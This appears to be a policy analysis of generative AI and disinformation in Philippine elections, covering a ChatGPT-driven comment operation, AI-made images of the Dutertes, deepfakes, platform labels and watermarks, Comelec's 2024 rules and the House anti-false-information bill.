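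Lanuza and colleagues, from the University of the Philippines and the Sigla Research Center, did fieldwork in local campaigns from October 2024 to March 2025, including in Cebu City and in Laoag, the Marcos family's home ground. They call the use of generative AI in the campaign "nascent". It ranged from cartoon-like greetings for politicians before the campaign to coordinated attacks on particular camps during it.

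Much of what they describe needed no AI. In Laoag, groups of local vloggers negotiated campaign work together. Residents dismissed the quarrel between President Marcos and his sister Imee as a family matter, and she still won more votes in the city than any other Senate candidate. In the mountains around Cebu City, people relied more on local leaders' endorsements than on campaigns. City residents worried about flooding, traffic and food prices, while local groups argued about other issues online. An earlier Sigla study, covered in PressOne.PH's *Disinformation drives 2025 midterm election narratives*, similarly found politicians returning to an old story in which they are persecuted underdogs.

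Fieldwork of this kind is good at showing why a message works in a particular place, but not how common AI fakes were nationally. It also ended in March, before the last six weeks of the campaign. The view that older methods had most of the effect fits the 2025 evidence better, but mainly because nobody has shown that a deepfake mattered much, not because anyone has measured the effect of deepfakes and found it small.

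### The ChatGPT comment operation

Counts of deepfakes don't include AI-written comments, a less visible use of the technology. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes a campaign that used ChatGPT to praise President Marcos and attack Sara Duterte, and connects it to Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing company. The operators had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about politics and suggest themes for replies, then write large batches of comments on each theme. The comments were usually ten words or fewer, in English or a mix of English and Tagalog. The operators also used ChatGPT to write their sales pitches. OpenAI does not name a client, so the case doesn't show that Marcos or his party paid for the work.

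From mid-February 2025 the operation ran five TikTok channels, which posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other accounts filled the replies with the generated comments. On Facebook the comments appeared under news stories by mainstream outlets. OpenAI found thousands of comments, but none had more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most had none. It banned the accounts, and the operators tried several times to return.

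OpenAI has an interest in reporting that the misuse of its product failed. Likes are also a poor measure of whether comments meant to flood a page worked. A reader who scrolls past forty remarks in favour of Marcos may decide that he is popular without liking any of them. OpenAI thinks the flooding was at best partly successful, which seems fair given how little evidence there is.

The operation shows how AI can help troll operations avoid detection. Identical captions exposed the fake accounts of 2016, but ChatGPT can easily vary the wording. Cabato, writing for the Influence Industry Project, also thinks AI has sped up disinformation by automating customised text. She cites VERA Files, which traced false stories of mass resignations in the army and police to accounts whose formulaic scripts suggested AI. Formulaic scripts are weak evidence, because human copywriters also use formulas. OpenAI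 had much stronger evidence in the operators' prompts. Facebook and TikTok could not see those prompts, so meeting Mendoza's demand that platforms take responsibility would not by itself have exposed this operation.

### AI campaigns after the midterms

AI material kept appearing after the vote. Fortune reported that Duterte's allies shared an AI video in June 2025 of schoolboys defending his daughter. Later that year, Philstar.com found more than a dozen deepfakes on TikTok in which senior politicians confessed to corruption in flood control projects. The campaign used an old trick to get these videos into people's feeds. According to PCIJ, it used thousands of throwaway comments to make TikTok's algorithm treat them as popular.

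In *‘Babification, tribute art’*, written for PressOne.PH, Allauigan (2026) examined a network of Facebook pages and counted nearly 130 AI images and videos of Rodrigo and Sara Duterte as toddlers. In one, a baby Sara practises witchcraft on a puppet that resembles Marcos. The first wave ran from mid-May to June 2025, too late to have much effect on the midterms, and supported the campaign to bring Rodrigo home from The Hague. The pages later turned to Sara's 2028 run for president. One reel from January 2026, with baby Sara in a bear jacket, had just over a million views. PressOne.PH compares the method to Prabowo Subianto's 2024 campaign in Indonesia, which made the former general look cuddly.

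These videos deceive nobody about the facts, since no viewer thinks that Sara Duterte is a toddler. The same network's "tribute art" was more deceptive because its captions presented AI images as real works that ordinary Filipinos had made from coconut shells or that admirers had made abroad. *Soft imagery, alternate realities* (Allauigan, 2026) reports that one piece of supposed shell art drew 290,000 likes on 5 May 2025, a week before the election, while Rodrigo Duterte was running for mayor of Davao City from detention. Automated accounts may have inflated that number, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed anything the ChatGPT comments achieved. The page that posted the image, Duterte News Info, described its content as AI-generated entertainment in 31 of the 34 posts examined, but this evidently did little to limit its reach.

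AI was essential to this campaign because it let a few people produce large numbers of pictures cheaply. Michel Andre del Rosario, a disinformation researcher, told PressOne.PH that small operations can now do what once took a team of 50, though he gave no data for that figure. Some of the pages earned money through Facebook's programme for creators. These earnings support Mendoza's complaint about profit better than the Meta fraud documents do, because they involve AI-made political material specifically. Kwentong Bubwit, the page behind the bear-jacket reel, also sold pillows of the baby politicians and advertised nappies, so its owners may care more about income than about who wins in 2028.

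AI was much less important in the two networks that DFRLab described in June 2026. Both used fake Facebook profiles to post repetitive comments and AI-generated images under the posts of left-wing activists. One was a domestic network that red-tagged the activists, particularly after the army killed two university students in a clash with rebels in April. The other was Spamouflage, which used the same comment sections to attack Marcos and promote Sara Duterte. DFRLab identified 50 Spamouflage profiles and found signs that the network had bought some of them from a dealer on Telegram.

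DFRLab has moderate confidence that the domestic network had links to an army unit, the 2nd Civil-Military Operations Battalion, or to people around it. One of the battalion's companies followed two of the network's pages when each had fewer than 200 followers. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, but one person could have followed both pages for the company, and DFRLab accepts that supporters or a private contractor could have run the network. DFRLab connected the accounts through copied comments, shared page likes and creation dates, much as Mendoza's team had done ten years earlier. The AI images helped link Spamouflage's Facebook profiles to its X accounts, because the same images appeared on both.

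Both kinds of fake are already circulating ahead of the 2028 elections. In March 2026, PressOne.PH's *Robredo, Marcos, Moreno did not announce alliance for 2028 elections* (2026) debunked an AI video of the three politicians announcing a pact. In late July, a Facebook user posted a video that appeared to show Sara Duterte taking the oath as president. VERA Files explained in *Video of Sara Duterte swearing in as ‘new’ PH president is FAKE* (2026) that someone had cut the word "vice" from footage of her real 2022 oath.

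## Labels, election rules and criminal penalties for AI fakes

Filipinos disagree about who should deal with AI fakes before 2028. Mendoza wants platforms to label them. In 2025 the election commission, Comelec, instead made candidates disclose their use of AI. Mendoza's fellow panellist Dominic Ligot wants to limit the reach of people who coordinate to spread falsehoods. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted for a bill that would imprison people who make or fund harmful fakes. Mendoza is not known to have commented on Comelec's rules or the House bill.

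### AI labels, watermarks and detection tools

A platform may label a post because the person who uploaded it said they used AI, or because the file carries a mark from the tool that made it. Some marks are visible, like a logo in the corner of a video. SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, adds a slight pattern to the picture or sound that people don't notice but Google's software can read. If a file has no mark, an investigator can run it through a detection tool, which looks for traces typical of AI output and estimates how likely AI is to have made it.

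On 14 June 2025, AY GRABE, a Facebook page that openly uses AI to present news and opinions, posted a video that had almost every available marker of AI content. It looked like a street interview in which three young men opposed the impeachment of Vice-President Sara Duterte. One said that many officials had confidential funds, so it was selective justice to single her out. VERA Files' *Clip of students calling VP Sara impeachment ‘selective justice’ is AI-GENERATED* (2025) lists the hashtag #AI on the post, an AI label from Meta and a visible watermark from Veo, Google's video generator. SynthID was present in 23 of the video's 29 seconds, covering the whole interview. An Indian deepfake analysis unit ran three more detection tools, and all pointed strongly to AI.

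The video still spread, and by 18 June copies of it had 8.6 million views and 57,100 shares. Senator Ronald dela Rosa, an ally of the Dutertes, shared it and said that the message mattered more. This is a problem for Mendoza's proposal, because a label helps only viewers who care whether a video is real. Viewers had good reason to care here. The political opinions in the video were ordinary, but the students voicing them didn't exist, so the video was no evidence of what students think.

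The numbers don't prove that labels are useless, because VERA Files doesn't report how many of the copies kept Meta's label, and an unlabelled version might have spread even further.

On 31 August 2026 a satirical Facebook page called RecRec posted a ten-second AI-generated video of President Marcos singing to reporters about the rain in Manila, with the label "AI parody" in the top right corner. Other users reposted it with the label cropped out or covered, and one caption called Marcos a drug addict. According to VERA Files' *Clip of PBBM singing about flooding in Manila AI-GENERATED* (2026), five of these copies had 996,921 views in total, almost as many as the original, which had over a million.

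Detection software was much less help with this video. The tool Hive Moderation scored the pictures at 7% and the speech at 56%, which VERA Files took to mean that the clip probably contained AI material. If the scores are probabilities, the first suggests that the pictures were not AI-generated, and the second is only slightly above even odds. The fact-checkers had far stronger evidence in RecRec's original, which carried a disclaimer, and in the real interview that the clip seemed to come from, in which Marcos did not sing about the flooding. Had RecRec been trying to deceive people, the fact-checkers would have had to rely much more on the singer's odd pronunciation and misused Tagalog words.

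An invisible watermark is harder to crop out than a caption. But SynthID can identify only material from tools that add its watermark, so a video may be fake even if SynthID detects no watermark.

### Meta's "High-Risk" label

Many Philippine fakes are made without AI, so even a perfect AI detector would not label them. *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes one. Days after Rodrigo Duterte's arrest in March 2025, a Facebook user shared footage of a protest in Serbia. Someone had added the caption "Netherland", chants of "Duterte" and a patriotic Tagalog song, although the crowd was carrying the Serbian flag.

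Meta's software flagged the original post as possible misinformation and put it in a queue for fact-checkers. They never reached it, and posts drop out of that queue after seven days. Meta temporarily showed the post lower in feeds outside the United States, but it still drew about 100,000 views. When a user complained about the reshared copy and then appealed, a human reviewer left it up.

Fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false. Meta automatically applies such a rating to identical or nearly identical copies, but the song made this version too different to match. The Oversight Board thought the difference trivial, but accepted that looser matching could lead Meta to wrongly label videos that used the same footage to debunk the hoax.

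The Board agreed that Meta should leave the post up, but found that the post should have carried a "High-Risk" label. This label is for realistic altered media that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important. Meta can use it without proof that AI was involved, and has a separate version for when there is proof. Anyone who tries to share a labelled post on Facebook gets a warning that it may be digitally altered.

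This would suit Philippine elections much better than a label for AI alone, because fact-checkers in 2025 found more than twice as many cheapfakes as deepfakes. The warning also appears just before someone shares the fake, when it has the best chance of changing their mind. The Board believes the warning would have reduced sharing, which is plausible, but the Board cites no measurements.

Meta uses the label sparingly, and only when a post reaches its internal specialists. It told the Board that this post had appeared two months before the midterms, so others had enough time to correct it. The Board replied that the arrest of a former president was itself a critical event. That seems right, and Meta's narrow reading would exclude most political crises.

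Labelling more posts also has drawbacks. The Board warned in an earlier case that if Meta labels only a few fakes, people may assume everything else is genuine. Once a post carries an AI label, Meta also bars fact-checkers from rating it merely for being inauthentic, although they can still rate a separate false claim in it.

According to the Board, Meta's ordinary "AI Info" label applied to images but not to video or audio. If that is correct, the label on the student interview probably depended on AY GRABE disclosing the use of AI. Meta requires users to disclose realistic AI video and may penalise those who don't, but a campaign trying to deceive voters will not do so voluntarily.

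### Limiting coordinated spread

Ligot's approach doesn't require finding out how each fake was made. Fact-checkers have to deal with every version of a hoax, and a network can produce dozens, but a platform can deal with them all by removing the network. In its comment to the Oversight Board, Rappler described the Serbian video as part of an "inauthentic and organized campaign", with multiple versions going viral. The comment was Rappler's rather than Mendoza's, but it fits well with her earlier research on fake accounts. Action against networks would also cover cheapfakes and the short ChatGPT comments that praised Marcos, without requiring the platform to rule on whether an opinion was true.

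The main difficulty is proving that accounts are coordinated. The EU observers' analyst found coordinated fake accounts very hard to detect. Fact-checkers told the Board that Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle, its old tracking tool, could not search the text in videos or match images. The platforms have much better data, but outsiders can't easily check how they use it. Volunteers who agree to post the same video on the same evening may also look like a troll farm, so mistakes would silence real supporters. Coordination isn't always necessary either, since a senator with a large following can spread a fake on his own.

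### Comelec's rules for the 2025 elections

In mid-2024, Comelec's chairman, George Garcia, initially proposed banning AI from the campaign, arguing that deepfakes defeat a campaign's purpose of informing voters. A ban would have been easy to understand, and with more than 43,000 candidates, Comelec could hardly judge every AI advertisement on its merits. But it would have outlawed harmless uses such as translation or a cartoon greeting.

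The Legal Network for Truthful Elections (LENTE), an election-law group, replied in June that Comelec should require transparency rather than control content. *COMELEC urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content* (Galaura, 2024) reports LENTE's finding that content rules in other countries had led to "censorship and abuse". LENTE's director, Ona Caritos, favoured platform labels and voluntary disclosure by campaigns. She also wanted a Comelec unit to monitor social media and a code of conduct for public relations firms, which LENTE had been requesting since 2019. LENTE's approach is much less open to abuse than a ban. In its paper, LENTE also argued that transparency is effective against disinformation because it makes the suppliers of political content seem more accountable. However, voluntary disclosure works best with the campaigns least likely to cheat.

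Oliver Xavier Reyes, who teaches law at the University of the Philippines, told the same Comelec forum in July that regulating platforms would be more effective than regulating campaigns. He also thought it would be safer constitutionally, because the speech isn't the platforms' own. Philippine courts treat rules about what people say as censorship, unlike rules about the time, place or manner of saying it. Reyes added that platforms favour whatever produces engagement, and that this commercial purpose justifies regulating them. His reasoning gives a legal basis for something close to Mendoza's argument about profit. It works well for a rule that covers all AI-made video, but less well for Meta's "High-Risk" label, because someone has to judge what the post claims and how important it is.

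Comelec officials at the forum were still considering a total ban, according to ABS-CBN News' *Comelec seeks to regulate AI, combat deepfakes in 2025 polls*. Garcia had dropped the idea by September. *No absolute ban of AI from poll campaign* quotes him telling a senator that AI "can be helpful if it is used properly".

Comelec's *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024), issued as Resolution 11064, required candidates and parties to disclose any use of AI in their campaign material, explain what they had manipulated and how much, and confirm that everyone shown had agreed to it. In a picture, the notice had to be at least as large as the largest text and stand apart from the rest, for example in a box. In a video, it had to be both written and spoken, at the beginning and the end. Campaigns also had to add watermarks or other data that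 would let people trace the material to its source.

Platforms had a much lighter duty than campaigns. They had to tell viewers that a post was AI-made only after Comelec's task force had notified them. Mendoza would give platforms the heavier duty. Comelec's decision to put it on campaigns makes sense for official advertisements, since a campaign knows whether it used AI and could lose its candidate. It does little about anonymous pages like the ones that posted the fake Marcos order and the boxing video of France Castro.

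For these, Comelec relied on a list of prohibited acts that applied to everyone. It covered bots and fake accounts, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, deepfakes, cheapfakes, subtly edited "soft fakes", "fake news" and undisclosed AI content. Using any of them to spread false information for or against a candidate, or about the electoral system, could be an election offence. *Comelec asked* (Aning, 2024) gives the penalties as up to six years in prison, a lifetime ban from public office and loss of the right to vote.

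The election monitoring group Kontra Daya called this "censorship in the guise of fighting fake news" and asked Comelec to repeal it. Its convenor, the journalism professor Danilo Arao, preferred teaching people to recognise false stories. The group's complaint that the definitions were too broad has some merit, because Comelec defined misinformation to include false claims spread without intent to mislead. Someone who shared a fake in good faith might therefore also have been at risk.

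The legal basis was also weak. The resolution relied on an election code offence that covers false reports meant to disrupt an election or confuse voters, but the code's examples are about ballots, postponements and polling places. Someone who faked a candidate's confession could argue that the offence did not apply.

Comelec did relax its registration rules. The original rules required candidates, parties and anyone else who ran a page mainly to promote or defeat a candidate to register their campaign accounts by 13 December 2024. The Makabayan coalition objected that this threatened free speech and privacy. *Comelec may repeal rule on socmed accounts registration* (2024) quotes the teachers' leader Antonio Tinio as saying, after a meeting on 5 November, that Garcia had "conceded that it is an overreach". Later that month Comelec exempted private individuals in Resolution 11064-A, citing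 their freedom of expression, as PTV News reported in *Comelec registration not required for private online accounts*. Comelec lost little by this, since people who run anonymous attack pages were unlikely to register them.

In February 2025 Comelec published a list of approved accounts and warned Senate candidates and party-list groups that had not registered theirs. *Comelec eyes shutdown of unregistered socmed campaigners* reports that Comelec threatened to have the platforms or the police take down the unregistered accounts. Later that month its task force filed a criminal complaint against Jeryll Harold Respicio, a candidate for vice-mayor in Isabela province, over videos that claimed to show how to rig the counting machines. The complaint relied on the Cybercrime Prevention Act, according to *Comelec files rap vs vice mayoral aspirant over poll manipulation videos* (2025). It evidently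 did not involve AI, but Garcia told GMA News that the task force would also file complaints over false claims against candidates. There is no known prosecution for an undisclosed deepfake.

Takedown requests seem to have mattered much more, and Meta granted nearly all of them. Victims also gained somewhere to complain. Castro turned to Comelec only months after her coalition, Makabayan, had criticised its rules.

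Arizona State University calls the resolution one of the first in the world to deal explicitly with AI in campaigns. Its country profile of the Philippines reports that election authorities in the Maldives and Bangladesh have consulted Comelec about their own rules, which suggests demand for such rules but doesn't show how well they worked. The resolution applies only to the 2025 elections and the parliamentary elections in the Bangsamoro region, so Comelec will need new rules for 2028, and none are known yet.

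### The Digital Media Anti-False Information Act

House Bill 9465 would apply all year round. Its lead author is Sandro Marcos, the House majority leader and the president's eldest son, and the House passed it in June 2026 by 286 votes to three. Anyone who knowingly creates, finances, directs or materially assists false information would face six to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to two million pesos (about $33,000), according to *Fake news bill in Philippines* (Cepeda, 2026). Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused intended verifiable public harm or a serious threat to national security. The bill also covers troll farms, bot networks and foreign-backed operations, as well as AI-made media that someone releases without disclosure in order to mislead the public, according to *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026).

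Platforms would have to open local offices, disclose sponsored content and publish transparency reports, according to Manila Bulletin's *House OKs anti-fake news, troll farms bill on 3rd reading* (2026). The government's technology department would check that they complied.

There is a reasonable case for some law of this kind. OpenAI could ban the accounts behind the pro-Marcos comments, but it could not punish whoever paid for them. A law against financing disinformation might punish the client as well as the contractor. Voluntary cooperation also has limits. In *DICT slams YouTube’s snub of anti-fake news efforts* (Ronda, 2026), the technology secretary, Henry Aguda, complains that YouTube keeps ignoring the government's attempts to take down harmful content. His complaint alone doesn't show whether YouTube is neglecting its users or protecting the government's critics.

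Many of the people who have investigated disinformation for years still oppose the bill. Sixty-seven newsrooms and more than 80 journalists have signed a statement against it. Karol Ilagan, who chairs the journalism department at the University of the Philippines, told Cepeda that legitimate measures "get weaponised" in the country. Officials have already used criminal libel against critics. Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center made a similar point about the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020, which also had a demanding test of intent but still led to the prosecution of government critics.

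Sandro Marcos called these concerns "actually very valid" and denied wanting to censor. The bill exempts journalism, satire, whistleblowing, academic work and criticism of the government. Bulatlat reports that the bill also doesn't treat liking or reposting a falsehood as spreading it unless the person knowingly took part in an offence. These are substantial protections, but most would help only after an investigation had begun. Josalee Deinla, who leads the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers, argues in CIVICUS LENS's *Responding to disinformation can’t mean giving the government a mandate* (2026) that the threat of arrest and legal costs would silence people long before any court reached a verdict.

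Deinla also disputes how strict the test of intent is. Cepeda reports that a conviction requires actual knowledge that the information is false, while Deinla writes that reckless disregard for the truth would also be enough. Under Deinla's test, a blogger who publishes a false rumour without checking it could be convicted even without knowing it was false.

Her most persuasive objection is to the balance of penalties. She thinks it makes sense to regulate advertising, recommendation systems and the businesses that profit from amplification. But platforms would face only warnings and administrative penalties, while individuals could go to prison for twelve years. Government agencies would have to correct their own misleading statements, but would face no penalty if they didn't. Anyone who accepts Mendoza's claim that platforms profit from fakes should want the harsher penalties to fall on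 platforms rather than individuals.

The bill would also do little about the two videos that fact-checkers examined. AY GRABE disclosed its use of AI, and Dela Rosa only shared the result. RecRec's song is satire. The bill could still apply to the people who cropped out the disclaimer, but prosecutors would have to show that they meant to do serious harm with a ten-second clip of singing about the rain. A conviction would carry a minimum sentence of six years.

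Some of the alternatives would give the state more power. One of three related Senate bills would let the justice department's cybercrime office order websites to remove or correct content, even before any finding that the content broke the law. The journalist Yvonne Chua (2026) warns in *More moves to regulate online disinformation* that several proposals seem to treat being a journalist as a reason for the maximum penalty.

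The House bill was still waiting for the Senate in early September 2026. The Senate committee responsible had lost its chairman in a leadership shake-up in June and by August had not begun to discuss the related bills. In October the government was taking a gentler approach. *PCO steps up drive vs fake news* (Flores and Porcalla, 2026) reports that the communications secretary, Lino Cayetano, promised to work more closely with media organisations against disinformation.
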